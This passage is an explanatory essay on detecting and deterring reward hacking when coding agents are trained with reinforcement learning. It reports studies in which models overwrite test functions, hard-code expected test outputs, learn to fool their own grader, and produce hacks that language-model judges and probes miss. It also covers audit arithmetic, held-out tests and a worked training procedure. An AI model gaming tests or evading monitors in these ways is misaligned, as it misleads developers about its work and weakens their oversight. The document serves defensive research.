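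A larger penalty P also lowers the qd that a developer needs. But training that divides scores by the standard deviation limits what a larger penalty can achieve, so it is safer to check more often and catch more than to rely on raising P.

### An experiment with imperfect monitors

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small Qwen model on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code overwrite the function that tested it. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. A monitor examined every attempt, so q was 1. A flagged attempt lost 3 points, which only cancelled the gain from a successful hack, so P was 0.

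To study accuracy on its own, the researchers simulated monitors that knew the truth but gave the wrong verdict at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. When the monitor was right 90% of the time, hacking was worth 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. (The model was solving about 35% of the problems honestly at the point where hacking tends to take off.)

These figures include false alarms, which the simple inequality leaves out. If the monitor also flags a share f of honest attempts, at the same cost, the condition becomes

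q × (d − f) > (1 − s) ÷ (1 + P)

At 90% accuracy, the left side is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the right side is 0.65, so an agent does better by working honestly. At 70% accuracy, the left side falls to 0.4 and the agent does better by hacking. An audit that often accuses honest workers therefore deters hacking less than you would expect from its catch rate.

Real monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy. One was a language model used as a judge, and the other was a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The simulated monitors made random errors, which have no pattern for a model to learn. With the real monitors, the model came to produce hacks during training that they tended to miss, so the catch rate d fell. A catch rate measured before training is therefore too optimistic, and the developer has to keep measuring it on fresh attempts.

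Small or rare penalties did not reduce hacking. Easier problems reduced it even without a monitor, as the inequality would suggest, since they raise s. Every unmonitored run ended in hacking on problems the model could initially solve 20% of the time, compared with 60% of runs on a set it could initially solve 49% of the time.

Penalties for hacking don't have to ruin honest performance. In *Countdown-Code*, a flat penalty for each detected hack kept hacking below 20% while the model continued to improve at the real puzzles. But every remedy in that study required some access to the true reward or to whether an attempt was a hack, so an auditor would need a source for that information.

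### Held-out tests and judging models

Held-out tests are the usual source. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used them to measure how far an agent's visible success overstates its real success:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One study gave coding agents 30 large tasks. The smallest was a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version), and the largest was an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the held-out tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and a held-out test might check that it can also group and filter the joined result.

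The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap varied widely. The gap's 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide.

One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. It wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a version that looked up the visible tests' expected results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program controlling the run selected the table version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

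Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. A large gap between the two pass rates therefore shows that the visible tests overstate how well the program works, but it does not show that the agent cheated. Held-out tests also miss things, so a small gap does not prove that the program is correct.

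Showing the agent more tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) judged held-out tests less favourably in *EVILGENIE*. They gave three coding agents 154 programming-contest problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit, and held back up to ten tests per problem. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were hacks, three relied on a rule of thumb that worked only for some cases, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more rule-of-thumb solutions passed the held-out tests as well.

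A judging model that read the problem and the finished program did better. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 as the judge caught every hack the researchers knew of and raised one false alarm, so the held-out tests added little. However, the comparison covers only 12 hacks in short contest programs, and judges have done much worse on larger software projects.

The choice of held-out tests may explain part of the disagreement. Gabor and colleagues held out a random part of an existing test collection, so a program fitted to patterns in the visible tests could also pass the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues wrote held-out tests that used the features in a different way, which is the better approach for developers. Even ordinary held-out tests are useful as a first filter, because running them costs less than having a model read and judge every program.

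### When the marker is part of the reward

The judge in the contest study didn't influence the agents, because nobody trained them on its verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used the verdict as the reward. They had a small Qwen model solve school maths problems, then asked the same model whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "yes".

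At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly as fast as in training with true answers. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would still approve. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse.

Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the correct answers to just 10% of the problems, and fell only slightly with answers to 1%.

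Surprisingly, 1% was nearly enough. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time and a perfect check covers 1% of cases, the audit inequality requires P to be greater than 9. The form of the reward may partly explain this. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a confident "no" can lower the reward far more than a "yes" can raise it. The researchers also did not divide by the standard deviation, which would have shrunk such a penalty. Training with a pass-or-fail reward might need many more true answers. A maths problem also has a single answer to reveal, whereas there are many good ways to test a program.

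Separating the marker from the worker tackles the conflict of interest more directly. In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues gave the test-writing model this reward at the start of training:

reward = ½ × share of its tests that are valid + ½ × (1 − share of tests that the program passes)

If all the tests are valid and the program passes every one, the test-writer earns 0.5. If the program passes only 40% of them, it earns 0.8. Easy tests therefore lower the test-writer's reward, whereas a single model that wrote both the program and the tests could gain from them. The reward needs to balance validity and difficulty, because the tests became trivial when the researchers rewarded only validity, and training became unstable when they rewarded only difficulty.

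The method produced slightly better programmers than the alternatives. The table shows average scores on three collections of programming problems.

| Size of model (parameters) | Separate test-writer | Human-written tests | One model doing both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.95% | 56.23% | 55.88% |
| 3 billion | 66.15% | 65.14% | 64.67% |
| 7 billion | 70.72% | 70.37% | 70.39% |

In the last column, the researchers had already prevented the worst self-dealing by hiding the program from the model while it wrote the tests. The training system also helped the separate test-writer by running each of its tests against a correct solution and replacing any wrong expected answer. So the results support separating duties when there is an answer key, but they give little evidence of how two models would do without one.

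An answer key is hard to do without, because models often write tests that are wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write extra tests to block known bad solutions to real software problems. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct solution. A judging model then assessed whether tests would block the bad solutions they were meant for. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. Developers should therefore run a model's self-written test on a program known to be good and on one known to be bad before relying on it.

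### What only a developer can do

AI developers can use an agent to search for ways to cheat before they train a model, whereas an employer can't have a copy of a new clerk try to falsify the accounts before the clerk starts work. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how, before training its models, the company had a "hack agent" look for ways to pass coding tasks without doing them, such as finding a leftover copy of the solution on the computer. Engineers removed what it found and ran it again, and they repeated this until it could no longer find a way that worked. The process uncovered many routes that they had not seen in earlier training.

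Xiaomi also checked whether the tests were reliable. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent independently judged whether each solution met the requirements. The tests were probably too weak if they passed a solution the auditor thought was wrong, and probably too strict if they failed one it thought was right.

During training, a grading model checked for remaining hacks and set their reward to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. That is encouraging, but with about 25,000 attempts per training step, it could still mean almost 500 hacks per step, plus any the grader missed. All the measures ran together, so it is also unclear how much each contributed.

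How many loopholes a search finds depends on how capable the searcher is. Rajan had two Claude models look for passing solutions that behaved differently from the correct one. The older model found them for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer one for 57.8% on average over three runs. If a weak searcher finds no loopholes, that is only weak evidence that a stronger agent won't find any during training.

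Developers can also repeat a training run to test a safeguard. Wong and colleagues took three runs in which a model had learned to cheat, built a probe from the model's outputs, and repeated the same runs with the probe as a monitor. Cheating did not take hold in any of them. The probe also suppressed cheating in new runs, but there the model's internal activity shifted in a way that made the probe less reliable. Repeating full runs would be too expensive for most commercial training, but a developer could do it for a small trial.

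Inspecting an agent's internal activity is most informative when the agent has not been trained to pass the inspection. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, the internal activity did not shift, although some runs still learned to cheat. A cautious developer would keep at least one probe and one set of held-out tests out of the reward.

### The procedure applied to one agent

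Suppose a company plans to train a coding agent on 50,000 attempts at 2,000 tasks from its own software. In each attempt, the agent writes ten tests and then a program, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes all ten. The company has trusted tests and a correct program for 400 of the tasks. It has borrowed four safeguards from the way it manages its staff: a pledge of honesty in the prompt, a warning that poor tests will go on the agent's record, a review by a second copy of the model, and a random audit of one attempt in 20.

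The pledge and the warning work only if the agent has the right motives, but the review and the audit depend mainly on the quality of the evidence.

Before training, the company samples 4,000 attempts at the 400 tasks with known answers. It runs each attempt's tests on the correct program and on five broken ones. In 60 attempts (1.5%), all six programs pass, so the tests are worthless. At that rate, the planned run would include about 750 such attempts. The agent's programs pass the trusted tests 30% of the time. The company then repeats the sample without the pledge or the warning and finds almost the same share of worthless tests. It therefore stops relying on them, but keeps a sentence in the prompt explaining that the tests should catch faults.

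The reviewer reads the tests without running them, and Rajan's results suggest that judgments made this way can be wrong about half the time. The company replaces the review with the six-program check.

Suppose the audit catches 80% of worthless tests and P is 1. Then qd is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, but the inequality requires (1 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.35, so the company would have to audit about 44% of attempts. It has trusted tests for only 20% of its tasks, so even if it audited every attempt at those, qd would be only 0.16. No audit the company can carry out would make cheating unprofitable, so it has to change the reward.

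The company sets aside 100 of the 400 tasks for measurement and trains on the other 300. Trusted tests, which the agent never sees, now determine the reward for the program. The agent earns a separate reward for its own tests. The company discards any test that rejects the correct program, and this reward is the share of broken programs that the remaining tests reject. Ten copies of the test with the already sorted list would earn the agent nothing for a broken program that returns its input unchanged. The company varies the broken programs so that the agent can't just learn to recognise them. As in MONA, the program's reward does not count towards the choice of tests.

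This leaves 1,600 tasks unused, which is a real drawback. The company could add some of them to a small trial run, with a separately trained test-writer, and check whether quality on the 100 reserved tasks drops. The maths experiment gives some hope that a minority of true answers may be enough, but the evidence is too weak to justify skipping the trial.

Before the main run, the company asks a copy of the agent, and then a stronger model, to earn full reward with useless tests. The company closes the loopholes they find and repeats the search.

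During training, the company uses the 100 reserved tasks to track the gap between the share of programs that pass the agent's own tests and the share that pass the trusted tests. At the start, 70% pass the agent's tests and 30% pass the trusted ones, a gap of 40 points. Some gap is normal, since tests written honestly can still miss bugs. If the figures later reach 75% and 60%, the gap has shrunk to 15 points and training is working. If they reach 95% and 35%, the gap has grown to 60 points, and the company should stop and return to an earlier version. It also has to check that the agent's tests still accept correct programs, because faulty tests that reject every program could also narrow the gap.

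After training, the company again compares the tests the agent writes when it expects a check with those it writes when it has good reason to expect none. The agent may have learned to anticipate its grader, even if it showed no sign of this before.

Once the agent is in use and its weights are fixed, auditing one job in 20 becomes reasonable again. The audit now only has to estimate how much of the work is faulty, not deter or correct faults, and it can do that whatever the agent's motives. If the agent completes 2,000 jobs and 100 random audits find no fault, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the jobs have a fault detectable by an audit. If the company later uses records of those jobs to train the agent further, faults that the audits missed could earn reward, and the company would have to repeat the checks.
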